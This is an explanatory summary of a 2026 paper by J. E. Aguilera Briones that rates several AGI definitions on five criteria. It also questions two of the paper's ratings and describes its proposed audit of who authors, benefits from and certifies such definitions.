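*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes criteria for choosing between AGI definitions. It doesn't ask which definition is true. It asks which would let independent assessors reach a public verdict, and rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

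- *Clear test:* can independent assessors reproduce the result?
- *Breadth:* must a system do well across very different domains?
- *Autonomy:* does the definition say whether a system has to act on its own?
- *Comparison:* does it specify the people or standard that a system must match?
- *Stability:* can people still interpret old results after a revision?

| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
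|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| CHC-based score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones built the first definition from common arguments, so no particular researcher proposed it. He doesn't total the ratings, because that would hide the differences between definitions.

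The CHC-based score ties with Chollet's approach for the best ratings. It gets only partial marks for stability because Hendrycks and colleagues can still change the weights and the way they adapt human tests. Chollet's approach also loses marks for stability because scores on ARC-AGI-2 aren't comparable with those on the first version.

Two of the high ratings for the CHC-based score seem too generous. Under the paper's own rules, a procedure that isn't fully specified should get only a partial rating for having a clear test, and many of the score's points depend on the grader's judgement. The high rating for comparison is based on population norms, but most of the points don't depend on a direct comparison with people.

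*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also proposes an audit of who wrote a definition, who benefits from its verdicts, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. The audit would record that Brockman was judging his own company's model and that Huang sells the chips behind it. Aguilera Briones says that such an interest doesn't make a claim false.

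For the CHC-based score, the audit notes that Hendrycks and colleagues did the grading themselves, with no outside body to hear an appeal.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them all himself. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether others would give the same ratings. Several independent raters could apply his published rules to the same definitions, and their disagreements would show which criteria need clearer wording.
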